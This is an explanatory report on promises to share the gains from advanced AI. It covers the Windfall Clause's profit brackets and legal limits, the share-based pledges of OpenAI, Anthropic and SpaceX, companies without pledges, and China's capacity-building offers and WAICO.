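# When the First to Build Advanced AI Never Promised to Share Its Gains

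## What is a promise to share the gains from AI, and whom does it bind?

A sharing pledge is a public or contractual promise, made before anyone knows the outcome, to give others part of the gains from advanced AI. Advanced AI means AI that can do most economically valuable work or change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI. It could make whoever controls it richer than any company in history, and proponents of sharing pledges think it will be easier to agree on how to divide that wealth before it exists.

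Suppose five developers are competing to build advanced AI. Three of them sign contracts to give away a fifth of any extreme profits, and the other two sign nothing. Ten years later, one of those two wins. Its systems do the work of accountants, programmers and chemists all over the world, and the profits go to its shareholders. Nobody has broken a promise, because the three signatories have no extreme profits to share and the winner never agreed to share its own. Governments may tax the winner, but the pledges give nobody a claim to its profits.

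### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out in some detail what such a contract could look like. A firm, called the signatory, promises a share of its future profits. A separate body, called the distributor, receives the money and passes it on.

The promise costs a firm a lot of money only if it earns a windfall. One suggested threshold is annual pre-tax profits of about 1% of gross world product (the value of everything the world economy produces in a year). No firm is known to have earned that much. Apple's profits in 2018 came to about 0.06% of world output, and Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, was the only firm estimated to be above 0.1%.

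The amount a signatory owes is calculated in brackets, much like income tax. The last column shows the calculation for a firm whose profits equal 5% of world output.

| Slice of profits, as a share of world output | Portion of that slice owed | Owed by a firm at 5% of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% of world output |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 0.8% of world output (a fifth of the 4 points above 1%) |
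| 10% to 100% | 50% | nothing, as profits stop short of this slice |

The firm owes 0.809% of world output, or about 16% of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues use a forecast of $268 trillion, in 2010 dollars, for the world economy in 2060. The firm would earn $13.4 trillion that year and pay out about $2.2 trillion of it. The average rate rises with profits, from just under 1% for a firm whose profits equal 1% of world output to about 10% at 2% and about 34% at 20%.

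A fixed dollar threshold would be simpler, but the contract ties the debt to world output because advanced AI might make the economy grow so fast that a profit that looks outrageous today could look ordinary. The rate rises so that a firm with close rivals pays little or nothing, while a firm that has pulled far ahead pays heavily. The total owed rises smoothly, so there is no threshold where hiding a little profit would sharply cut a firm's debt. The 1% bracket is mostly for practice. It roughly matches what a typical large American company already gives to charity, and a firm that has paid it for some years will find it harder to tell a court that it never meant the contract seriously.

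O'Keefe and colleagues offer all this as a proof of concept, so the numbers should be treated only as illustrations. Profit is also hard to measure. They would count the profits of subsidiaries, so that a signatory could not avoid payment by shifting its earnings to a sister company. They also consider using stock market value as the base because it is harder to lower on purpose, though a firm could then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

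O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would get the money, but they sketch three possible distributors. One is a fund whose expert managers make grants to whatever improves global welfare most per dollar. Another is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The third is a fund that pays teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals. Much of the appeal is that all three would work across borders, whereas a national tax on the same profits would mostly benefit the citizens of the country that levied it.

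### Why firms might sign early

The promise has to come *ex ante*. In *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter conference version, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) use the term to mean that the clause should take effect before any single firm has a serious prospect of earning windfall profits. At that stage nobody knows who will pay, and a small chance of paying a great deal far in the future costs a firm little.

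Their example puts a figure on "cheap". A firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, at which point it would owe about $488 billion a year, and for simplicity it goes on owing that for ever. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the entire stream of payments is worth about $65 billion in 2019. One per cent of that is about $649 million. For comparison, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million in the same 2010 dollars. The comparison is kinder to the clause than it first looks, because it sets the cost of the whole commitment against one year of Gilead's giving. (O'Keefe and colleagues discount by multiplying by 0.9 for each year. Dividing by 1.1, the more usual method, gives about $1.1 billion, which hardly changes the point.)

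The odds of earning those profits do change the cost. If the same firm had a 50% chance of the same profits, with payments starting in five years, the same method would put the cost at about $1.4 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues call the project time-sensitive because signing becomes very expensive once a firm can foresee the windfall.

The law pushes in the same direction. Directors of an American company owe duties to its shareholders, and courts in Delaware, where a large share of big American corporations are incorporated, expect corporate gifts to be reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge a clause by its expected cost on the day it is signed, and they compare the clause to stock options. In 2005 Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that later brought him over $5.3 billion before tax, although investors had valued the whole company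 at only $100 million earlier that year. The grant looks absurd in hindsight, but it was probably ordinary pay when it was made. The argument seems sound for a firm with a remote chance of a windfall, but much weaker for one that is close to getting it. O'Keefe and colleagues also concede that courts might depart from precedent because the contract is so novel.

A signatory would benefit before it had to pay. It would gain public goodwill and find it easier to recruit researchers who care about such promises, and governments might be less inclined to seize the firm or tax it heavily. O'Keefe and colleagues also take seriously the worry that investors would move to rivals that had promised nothing.

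### Money, access and resources

The Windfall Clause covers only money, but a developer can promise other things. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possibilities into financial proceeds, access to AI systems, and the resources for building them.

Financial proceeds are a portion of company profits, company shares, or tax revenue. People can spend money on anything, including things unrelated to AI, but it is also what companies and their shareholders have the strongest reasons to keep. Dennis and colleagues note that OpenAI's early cap on investors' returns, with the excess going to a non-profit, was similar in spirit to a Windfall Clause.

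Sharing access means letting more people use finished systems, through cheap or free applications, interfaces that other programmers can build on, or published models that anyone can run. How much people gain then depends on what they can do with that access. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet connection, and in January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription, at $20 a month, cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in the poorest countries.

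Resources for building AI include computing power, training data, skilled people, and knowledge of training methods. With these, a country could develop its own systems in its own languages and depend less on foreign firms. But each is of little use without the others, and sharing them widely could also help people who want to build something dangerous.

A developer that pledges to make its systems available to everyone has not pledged a share of its profits, and could keep its word while charging every user. The three are also not equally likely to be shared if an outsider wins. A winner that wants customers has a commercial reason to sell access widely, whether or not it ever promised to, but it has no comparable reason to give away its profits.

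### Why outsiders owe nothing

In the example of the five developers, a distributor has contracts with the three signatories but none with the winner, so it has no promise from the winner to enforce in court. A contract creates duties for the parties who agreed to it, and a rival's agreement does not bind the winner.

A one-sided public pledge reaches no further, and sometimes less far. American courts can enforce a promise even when the person making it got nothing in return. Under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, the maker may have to keep a promise if they should have expected others to rely on it and others did. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that an influential summary of American contract law drops the need to prove reliance when the promise is a gift to charity, while California and New York still require that proof. Under either version, the doctrine applies only to the party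 that made the promise, so it gives a charity no grounds to sue a company that made none.

States are in much the same position. A government can commit itself by a formal declaration. The *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006), from the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, treat such declarations as capable of creating legal obligations. Under the ninth principle, one state's declaration creates no obligation for other states. If the United States promised to share its AI revenue, China would owe nothing as a result, and vice versa.

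Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs how treaties work, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a state that is not a party to it, unless that state consents. The commentary chapter *Article 34* traces the rule to the sovereignty and independence of states, and sums it up with a Latin maxim that agreements neither harm nor benefit outsiders. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025) covers a parallel article that extends the rule to international organisations, which would matter if a joint international laboratory built advanced AI. So if forty countries agreed to pool their taxes on AI profits and the first developer of advanced AI was based in a forty-first, that country would have no duty to contribute.

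The rule has exceptions, but they help little here. A state outside a treaty can take on one of its duties by accepting it in writing, but this still requires the state's consent. Under Article 38 of the Convention, a treaty rule can also come to bind outsiders as customary law, once states in general follow it and regard it as law. No such custom could have grown here, because countries have no settled practice of sharing AI profits with each other.

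Unlike a promise, ordinary legislation can bind a company without its agreement, so a government can tax the first company to build advanced AI even if that company never promised to share its gains. But the power to tax belongs to the states where the company operates or earns its money, and each decides for itself whether to share the revenue with people abroad.

### Coverage, and who ends up with the gains

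Since a pledge reaches only those who make it, counting signatures is a poor guide to how much protection the pledges give. The better measure is coverage: the probability that the winner is a signatory. The winner here is whichever actor ends up controlling most of the gains from advanced AI. If $p_i$ is the probability that actor $i$ wins, given that somebody does, and $S$ is the set of signatories, then

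$$\text{coverage} = \sum_{i \in S} p_i$$

In an invented example with five developers, the three signatories have chances of 15%, 10% and 5% of building advanced AI first. The two that refused to sign have 40% and 20%, and the remaining 10% belongs to some developer not yet on any list. Three of the five have signed, but coverage, the chance that the winner is a signatory, is only 30%. It would still be 30% if twenty more companies with no real chance of winning signed, while the strongest holdout's signature would raise it to 70%. Coverage leaves out how generous a pledge is and whether the winner would honour it, so it is best read as an upper limit on what pledges can achieve.

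The definition refers to the winner rather than the first to build advanced AI because they may be different parties. A rival might copy the breakthrough within months and earn more from it, a government might take over the laboratory, or the laboratory might be sold.

O'Keefe and colleagues have an answer to the last case. Suppose a signatory owns AI assets worth $X trillion, and its shareholders would keep a third of that under the clause. A buyer that has signed nothing offers half of X. The sale price is itself profit, so the clause applies to it too, and the shareholders would keep only a sixth of X if they sold. They should therefore refuse any offer below X, and at X or more the distributor receives at least as much as it would have without the sale.

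This works when the seller knows what it has, but years earlier it may not. Under the illustrative brackets, a laboratory that sells itself for 0.1% of world output, or $268 billion on the 2060 forecast, owes nothing on the sale, even if the buyer later earns a windfall. Unless the contract forbids a sale to a buyer that has not signed, the pledge ends up binding a company that has nothing left to share. Courts may not help much afterwards, because judges in the Delaware cases that O'Keefe and colleagues collect, for a different purpose, are reluctant to undo the rights of a purchaser who acted in good faith.

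Government control also makes the gains harder to measure. O'Keefe and colleagues count nations, universities and groups of researchers as possible "firms", but they note that the brackets would need a measure other than profit for anything that isn't a for-profit company. A state that took over the leading laboratory and used its systems in its army, tax office and industries could control most of the gains without ever reporting a profit to which the 20% rate could apply.

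## Which companies outside China have promised to share their gains?

As of December 2026, three AI developers outside China have promised the public some of their gains: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude; and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which owns the AI developer xAI. None has signed a Windfall Clause, which would take part of each year's profits. Their promises instead consist mostly of shares in the company, which give the owner a claim on future profits.

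| Company | What it has promised | How much | To whom | Who can change it | Does it grow with success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Part-ownership by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation | 26% of the company after October 2025, plus a warrant for more | Causes the foundation chooses | The foundation, under the eye of state attorneys general | In value, yes. The warrant adds shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years |
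| Anthropic (the company) | Shares for a fund that it owns | 5%, plus up to 2% for each 50% rise in the share price | Undecided: perhaps charities, perhaps groups of people directly | Anthropic's board, and later four named managers | Yes, if the board agrees each time |
| Anthropic (founders and staff) | Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares; company match for staff donations | With the fund, about 20% of the company | Causes the donors choose | Each founder can withdraw | In value only |
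| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Two shares for each American child | About 1% of the company | Children with a government-backed savings account | SpaceX and Musk | In value only |
| Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | No apparent promise about gains from AI | – | – | – | – |

### OpenAI

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of everyone, but it did not specify how much it would share or with whom. OpenAI also said that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. OpenAI's help would not oblige the project to share its gains with the public.

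OpenAI made a more concrete promise in 2019, when the original non-profit set up a company that could take investors' money and capped what those investors could earn. The earliest investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. No other leading developer has come as close to a Windfall Clause. OpenAI's version was stricter above the cap, where the non-profit would receive everything, while the clause's top bracket takes only half.

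The cap lasted until October 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had explained the change to employees that May, arguing that a cap made sense when it looked as though one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. From the public's point of view, this is backwards. The cap is the most important part of the arrangement if one company does dominate, and it costs investors little if many compete, since profits may never reach it.

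In place of the cap, investors received ordinary shares, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company. That stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, more than the endowment of the Gates Foundation, according to *From Carnegie to Claude*, an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express. The foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to obtain more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI didn't say how many shares when it announced the deal.

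A simplified example shows what the public gained and lost. Suppose investors had put $10 billion into a company under a cap of 100 times their investment, which limited their total return to $1 trillion. If the company became worth $1.2 trillion, the cap would leave the non-profit $200 billion, while a 26% stake would be worth $312 billion. If it became worth $10 trillion, the cap would leave the non-profit $9 trillion, while the stake would be worth $2.6 trillion. The stake is worth more until the company reaches about $1.35 trillion. Above that, the cap leaves the non-profit more, and the gap grows with the company's value. The warrant would narrow that gap by an unknown amount. However, a cap benefits the public only if it is still in place when investors reach it, and OpenAI removed its cap.

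The foundation still controls the company and has started giving money away, though slowly relative to its wealth. In October 2026 the Associated Press (AP) reported, on the website of Boston 25 News, that the foundation had committed $1 billion for the year. That is less than 1% of what its stake was worth a year earlier. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027. New shares usually reduce the percentage that existing owners hold, so the foundation's 26% stake may shrink.

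OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026, according to the same report. The fund would own a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to people, including those who own no investments. Altman has also talked to lawmakers in both parties about giving the public equity in AI companies. But OpenAI has not committed any of its own shares to the fund, and it will owe nothing under the proposal unless a government acts on it.

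### Anthropic

Anthropic announced its pledge on 18 October 2026, a month before it first sold shares to the public. The company committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board could then choose to add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline that the company had not yet set.

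Anthropic's final prospectus for its share offering gave many of the missing details a month later. According to a Japanese news report on it, 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), Anthropic has already transferred about 847 million shares to the fund, worth some $70 billion at the offer price of $83. That was 5% of the company's shares as counted in June, but the offering created nearly a billion more, so the fund now holds slightly less than 5%.

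The $83 price is also the baseline for the additions. The first milestone is 50% above it, at $124.50, and each later one is 50% above the one before, which puts the second at $186.75 and the fifth at about $630. A tenfold rise would take the price to $830, short of the sixth milestone at about $945, so the fund could reach 5% plus five times 2%, or 15%. The total would be nearer 14% if Anthropic created new shares for each addition, because those would dilute the ones already in the fund. To meet a milestone, the shares must close above it on at least 90 of 120 consecutive trading days, and their average close over the 10 days before the addition must be above it too.

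Anthropic compares the scheme to executive pay at technology companies, where executives often receive more shares as the company becomes more valuable. Here the shares would go to the public. O'Keefe and colleagues also used stock options as a comparison when arguing that the Windfall Clause could be defended in court. But an executive who meets the targets can normally insist on being paid, whereas Anthropic's board decides each time whether to add anything, up to a maximum of 2%.

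Anthropic says that about a fifth of its shares will go to the public good, counting the founders' and employees' pledges. The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares. Their holdings, as listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, add up to about 1.7 billion shares, so 80% of them would be roughly 8% of the company. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, another AP report, values the pledge at $112 billion. The fund's 5% brings the total to about 13%, so the other 7 points or so must come from employees.

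Anthropic matches the shares its staff donate, and about half of employees take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026) reports that the match is one-for-one for people hired since May 2024. The programme cost Anthropic $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about 6% of operating expenses.

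The founders' portion is much less certain. Anthropic says in its prospectus that these pledges are voluntary, non-binding statements of intent that the founders can revoke. The largest part of the 20% therefore depends on the seven founders not changing their minds.

The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, so the 847 million shares have moved from the parent company to its subsidiary. Unlike a private foundation, the fund does not have to publish its tax returns or pay out at least 5% of its endowment each year, which on $70 billion would be about $3.5 billion. Anthropic says it will report on the fund's activities and won't use its shares for lobbying or political donations, but it has not decided who will benefit. It has mentioned large gifts to charities and direct payments to particular groups, perhaps workers whose jobs AI has disrupted.

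For now the board decides where the money goes. Once it approves separate rules for the fund, four managers will take control. Three are Anthropic co-founders: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, the president; and Jack Clark. The fourth is Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic.

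The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders control the vote for the other three through a special share (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Ordinary investors therefore can't easily force the board to stop adding to the fund, and the public can't force it to continue. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's first public filing.

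AP asked several specialists about the October announcement, and most of them wanted to know more. Brian Mittendorf, who chairs the accounting department at Ohio State University, thought it showed only an intention to act later. Anthropic has since transferred the shares, but to its own subsidiary, which only partly answers his objection. He also pointed out that an LLC can make payments that a charity cannot, which leaves it unclear how the public benefits. Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but found it too abstract to judge.

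Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, was harsher. He accused Anthropic of currying public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure. But the company gains no tax advantage by leaving the shares in the LLC, which counts against the cynical reading. Mittendorf and Katherina Rosqueta, who directs a centre on philanthropy at the University of Pennsylvania, noted that Anthropic can claim a tax deduction only when the shares reach a public charity.

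Anthropic's legal form helps too. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company would have more trouble defending a gift of this size. But the duty to balance is loose and does not specify how much the board must give. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told AP that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Anthropic has not yet faced that test with the fund, because it gave the shares when investors were eager to buy.

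### SpaceX and xAI

Musk's pledge began as a reply to Anthropic's. He recommended giving shares directly to the public, and on 19 October he promised one SpaceX share to "every kid in America" the following year. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* put the value at close to $11 billion and noted that Musk had not explained how the giveaway would work.

Musk doubled the offer on 25 November. SpaceX would give one share in December, and Musk would give another in June 2027, when the rules that stop insiders from selling soon after a stock market debut no longer apply to him. At the 25 November price of $127.44 a share, the two gifts were worth $18.6 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk says he will give two SpaceX shares* (2026).

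SpaceX's own statement is narrower than Musk's. *One from the company and one from me personally* (Roy, 2026) quotes the company as promising one new share to every "currently active" Trump Account, a tax-advantaged savings account for American children, with Musk matching the number. The United States has about 73 million children and, by the White House's count, nearly 70 million accounts. A child without an account would apparently miss out, and children in other countries get nothing. Families can't sell the shares until five years have passed or until the end of the year in which the child turns 17, whichever comes first.

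According to Quinn's *Musk Doubles SpaceX Share Offer to US Kids*, SpaceX has about 13.5 billion shares. Giving two to each of 73 million American children would take 146 million shares, or about 1.1% of the company. If the share price rose tenfold, each child's gift would go from about $255 to about $2,550, but the children together would still own 1.1%. Musk has called the first share "the first of many" without giving a number, a date or a condition for the rest. If xAI built advanced AI, neither he nor SpaceX would have to give the children another share.

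### How close do these come to a Windfall Clause?

In size, OpenAI's and Anthropic's pledges compare surprisingly well with the clause. The clause's rate rises with profits, so the result depends on the size of the windfall. If the OpenAI Foundation kept its full 26%, its claim would be bigger than the clause's until profits passed about 13% of world output. The 5% in Anthropic's fund would be bigger only up to about 1.3%. (The comparison slightly flatters the shares, because shareholders are paid out of profits after tax, and the clause uses profits before tax.)

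Anthropic's additions could take the fund well past what the clause would require. Suppose the company's profits reached 5% of the $268 trillion world economy that O'Keefe and colleagues use for 2060, and investors valued it at 20 times its profits. It would then be worth about 180 times its $1.5 trillion value at the stock market debut. That is enough for twelve steps, which would bring the fund to 29% before any dilution, compared with 16% under the clause. But the 24 points above the initial 5% would all be optional, and the board would be deciding whether to give them away when each 2% was worth trillions of dollars, a decision the clause is meant to settle in advance.

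A Windfall Clause also creates a debt to a separate distributor, which can go to court if the firm doesn't pay. OpenAI's arrangement is similar, because the foundation is a separate legal body and already owns its shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, negotiated conditions before the 2025 restructuring went ahead. Anthropic owns the fund from which it is supposed to give money away. Musk's gift is the smallest of the three but would be the hardest to reverse, because it would create millions of separate owners and he could not take the shares back once they were in those owners' accounts.

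Shares help with one weakness of the clause, which is that a laboratory could be sold early to a buyer that has promised nothing. A fund that owned 5% of the laboratory would get 5% of the price, but it would miss whatever the buyer later earned unless it took payment in the buyer's shares. Shares might do no better than the clause, though, if a government took over the laboratory and paid no dividends.

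### Companies with no pledge

Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon appear to have made no promise to share gains from advanced AI. It is harder to confirm that a company has made no promise than to confirm that it has made one, and any of them could announce one at any time. But in October 2026 the Los Angeles Times found only old precedents for Google and Meta, neither of which concerned AI.

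In 2005 Google committed 1% of its profits and equity to Google.org, its philanthropic division. That is about what the clause would require of a firm in the lowest bracket that owes anything, and the rate doesn't rise if Google becomes enormously rich. In 2015 Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, pledged 99% of their Facebook shares, then worth about $45 billion, to their own LLC. The pledge doesn't cover the gains of Meta's other shareholders.

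Newer laboratories such as Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and France's Mistral don't seem to have made sharing pledges either.

Some of these uncommitted companies would profit even if a signatory built advanced AI first. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to Zinner, which together is nearly six times the public benefit fund's share. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after its restructuring, slightly more than the OpenAI Foundation. None of the three has promised to share any of its earnings from these stakes.

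The White House Accord of September 2026 is aimed at dangerous or badly run AI, and a company could follow it without sharing any of its gains. President Trump hosted the heads of Nvidia, Meta and other technology companies, who signed what he described as a morally binding agreement to help police AI. The National reports that the document encourages companies to monitor their models during training, give an internal team the power to check that those controls work, bring in an external auditor, and have an independent committee oversee the team.

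## What have Chinese laboratories and the Chinese state promised?

In China, most promises about AI's benefits come from the government. Officials often say that every country should gain from AI, and they have offered other countries training, technology and help with infrastructure. But neither the state nor any leading Chinese laboratory is known to have promised outsiders a share of AI profits.

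### The state's promises

Xi Jinping, China's president, set out the government's position in 2023 in the Global AI Governance Initiative. According to the magazine India's World, China wanted international cooperation that balanced innovation with safety and took account of poorer countries' development needs.

In July 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution, sponsored by China and supported by the United States, on helping countries build their capacity to use AI. The Assembly encouraged governments to share knowledge, train people and transfer technology on terms both sides accept. The resolution is only a recommendation, so it does not oblige any country to do these things.

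Funding for this kind of help is also voluntary. *人工智能能力建设的创新自愿筹资备选方案* (2025), the UN Secretary-General's report on how to fund AI capacity building, sets out options that all depend on donors choosing to give. The Secretary-General warned that countries without their own capacity might end up only consuming AI designed elsewhere, or supplying the resources for it.

China's AI Capacity-Building Action Plan followed in September 2024 and aimed to give developing countries infrastructure and technical expertise. Its most concrete promise was to hold ten training programmes and seminars for those countries by the end of 2025. The promise is small, but outsiders could check whether China kept it.

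In its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, China called for help for poorer countries in "truly accessing and utilizing AI", a phrase quoted in Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), but did not say how much computing power, data or money it would supply itself.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In 2025 Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The proposal referred to sharing the "opportunities" of China's AI growth and removing barriers to the flow of talent, data and technology, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, among them Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Russia. Eight more soon joined, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, and by November China's foreign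 ministry counted 38 founding members. No G7 or EU country had signed at the launch, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*.

WAICO is still being set up, though it has already held a first summit in Beijing. China's legislature approved the agreement establishing it on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first country to ratify. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, a Russian business report, says the agreement takes effect on 26 November. That date may apply only to Russia, because a Russian government decree accepting the agreement took effect the same day.

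A council of member states makes WAICO's decisions, and a secretariat carries them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists three priorities for WAICO: building members' AI skills through training and joint research, matching countries that need technology with those that supply it, and supporting the United Nations' work on AI. The article mentions no duty to share profits.

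Xi also said at the launch that China would provide about 5,000 training places through cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and deploy an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. Even if all 5,000 places went to WAICO's 37 other members, each would get about 135. At an assumed cost of $10,000 a place, the training would cost $50 million, against about $70 billion for the shares in Anthropic's fund. Training and shares are different kinds of help, but the gap gives a sense of how little China has promised in specific amounts.

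The foreign ministry's language can sound more generous than that. In November its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China would let all countries share AI's "opportunities and dividends" (in Chinese, *hongli*), according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). *Hongli* also means the dividend a company pays its shareholders, but officials use it loosely for benefits of any kind, and Guo's examples were practical cooperation and capacity building.

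| Initiative | What kind of commitment? | Profits | Access to AI | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolution, July 2024 | Recommendation to all states | Nothing | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Capacity-building plan, September 2024 | China's own political promise | Nothing | General offers of help | Ten programmes by the end of 2025 |
| Global governance plan, July 2025 | Political statement | Nothing | A goal, with no amounts | A goal, with no amounts |
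| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Treaty | No known duty | A goal | A priority, with no known amounts |
| Xi's offers at the WAICO launch | China's own political promise | Nothing | A weather-warning system | About 5,000 places |

The United States and China also announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. The Business Times describes it as a practical effort to put guardrails around their technology race. Neither government is known to have promised anyone a share of the gains as part of it.

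A pledge from the Chinese state would be worth more than one from any single Chinese company. The government can tax any firm in the country or direct that firm's spending, so its pledge could cover gains made by DeepSeek, Alibaba and start-ups that are still unknown. So far, the government has promised to help other countries use AI, but it has not promised them a share of what Chinese companies or the state might earn from AI.

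### What the laboratories have said

DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are among China's leading AI developers, and none has a widely known pledge about windfall gains. This is weaker evidence that no pledge exists than the similar finding for Google or Meta, because a founder's gift or a clause in a company's articles might appear only in Chinese-language filings and get little attention abroad.

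The closest thing to a statement about excess profits comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. He told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that DeepSeek set its prices a little above cost, so that it neither lost money nor made excessive profits. He also thought AI should be cheap enough for everyone to use.

If DeepSeek kept to that policy after building advanced AI, much of the gain would reach its customers as low prices, and there might be no windfall to give away. But Liang was describing a pricing policy, which he can change and which covers only what DeepSeek sells. He also co-founded the hedge fund that launched DeepSeek, and a fund with exclusive use of a much better AI system could make money in financial markets without selling access to it.

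Alibaba's case is more openly commercial. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said he wants the company's Qwen family of AI models to become the Android of the AI era. Google gives Android away to phone makers and earns money from the services built around it. Alibaba's free models can similarly bring paying customers to its large cloud business.

Chinese companies do sign voluntary promises on other matters. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish plans for managing severe risks and to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not keep those risks below limits they had set. They also promised to use AI to help with the world's greatest challenges. This last promise comes closest to a promise to share gains, but a company could keep it by developing a cancer drug and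 selling it at a profit.

In December 2024 a Chinese industry body, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, published its own safety commitments. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu. They agreed to test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and be more open about how their systems work.

The Seoul commitments contained no clause on profits, so the absence of profit-sharing pledges in China may be weak evidence of what Chinese companies would do if asked. Still, a company can take part in international AI agreements without owing the public any of its future earnings.

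### Open models

Several Chinese companies already give away something valuable by releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Moonshot released Kimi K3 this way in July 2026, and it ranked close to the best American models on some tests. Chatham House cites a count of nearly one billion downloads for Alibaba's Qwen models. The users include people and companies in countries that have no agreement with China.

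This kind of sharing doesn't depend on a company becoming rich, and may even stop it from becoming rich. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of comments collected by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, the economist Alicia García Herrero argues that nobody can keep charging high prices for a model that anyone can copy. Competition among Chinese laboratories pushes prices down further, and companies with impressive technology make very little profit from it.

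A Windfall Clause would collect almost nothing from Chinese companies that release their model weights. Their users benefit anyway, so the lack of a profit pledge matters less while the releases continue. The releases may stop, though, because a company has good reason to release a model slightly behind its rivals' but much less reason to release one that can do most of the world's work. No Chinese developer is known to have promised to publish the weights of its most advanced systems regardless of their value.

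The Chinese government could also stop companies from releasing their model weights. Chatham House, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' weights. The reported talks don't show that Beijing has decided to stop releases. If it did, copies that people have already downloaded would keep working, but they might never get later and better models.

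### The "common prosperity" donations

China has also shown that it can get money from technology companies quickly. In August 2021 Xi called for "common prosperity", a campaign against inequality in which rich people and companies would return more of their wealth to society. Within two days Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, promised 50 billion yuan, on top of a similar promise in April, for a total of 100 billion yuan (about $15.5 billion). In September Alibaba also promised 100 billion yuan, to be spent by 2025.

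Alibaba and Tencent each pledged roughly two-thirds of a recent year's profit. Neither would have owed anything under the Windfall Clause, because their profits were far too small. Regulators were putting pressure on the whole industry at the time and had fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan that April for abusing its market power, so the pledges are hard to read as spontaneous.

The money was also meant mainly for people in China. Tencent's programme covered incomes for poor families, health care, rural areas and schools. Alibaba's list included help for small businesses and a 20 billion yuan fund in its home province of Zhejiang. Some of the projects looked a lot like investments the company might have made for its own reasons.

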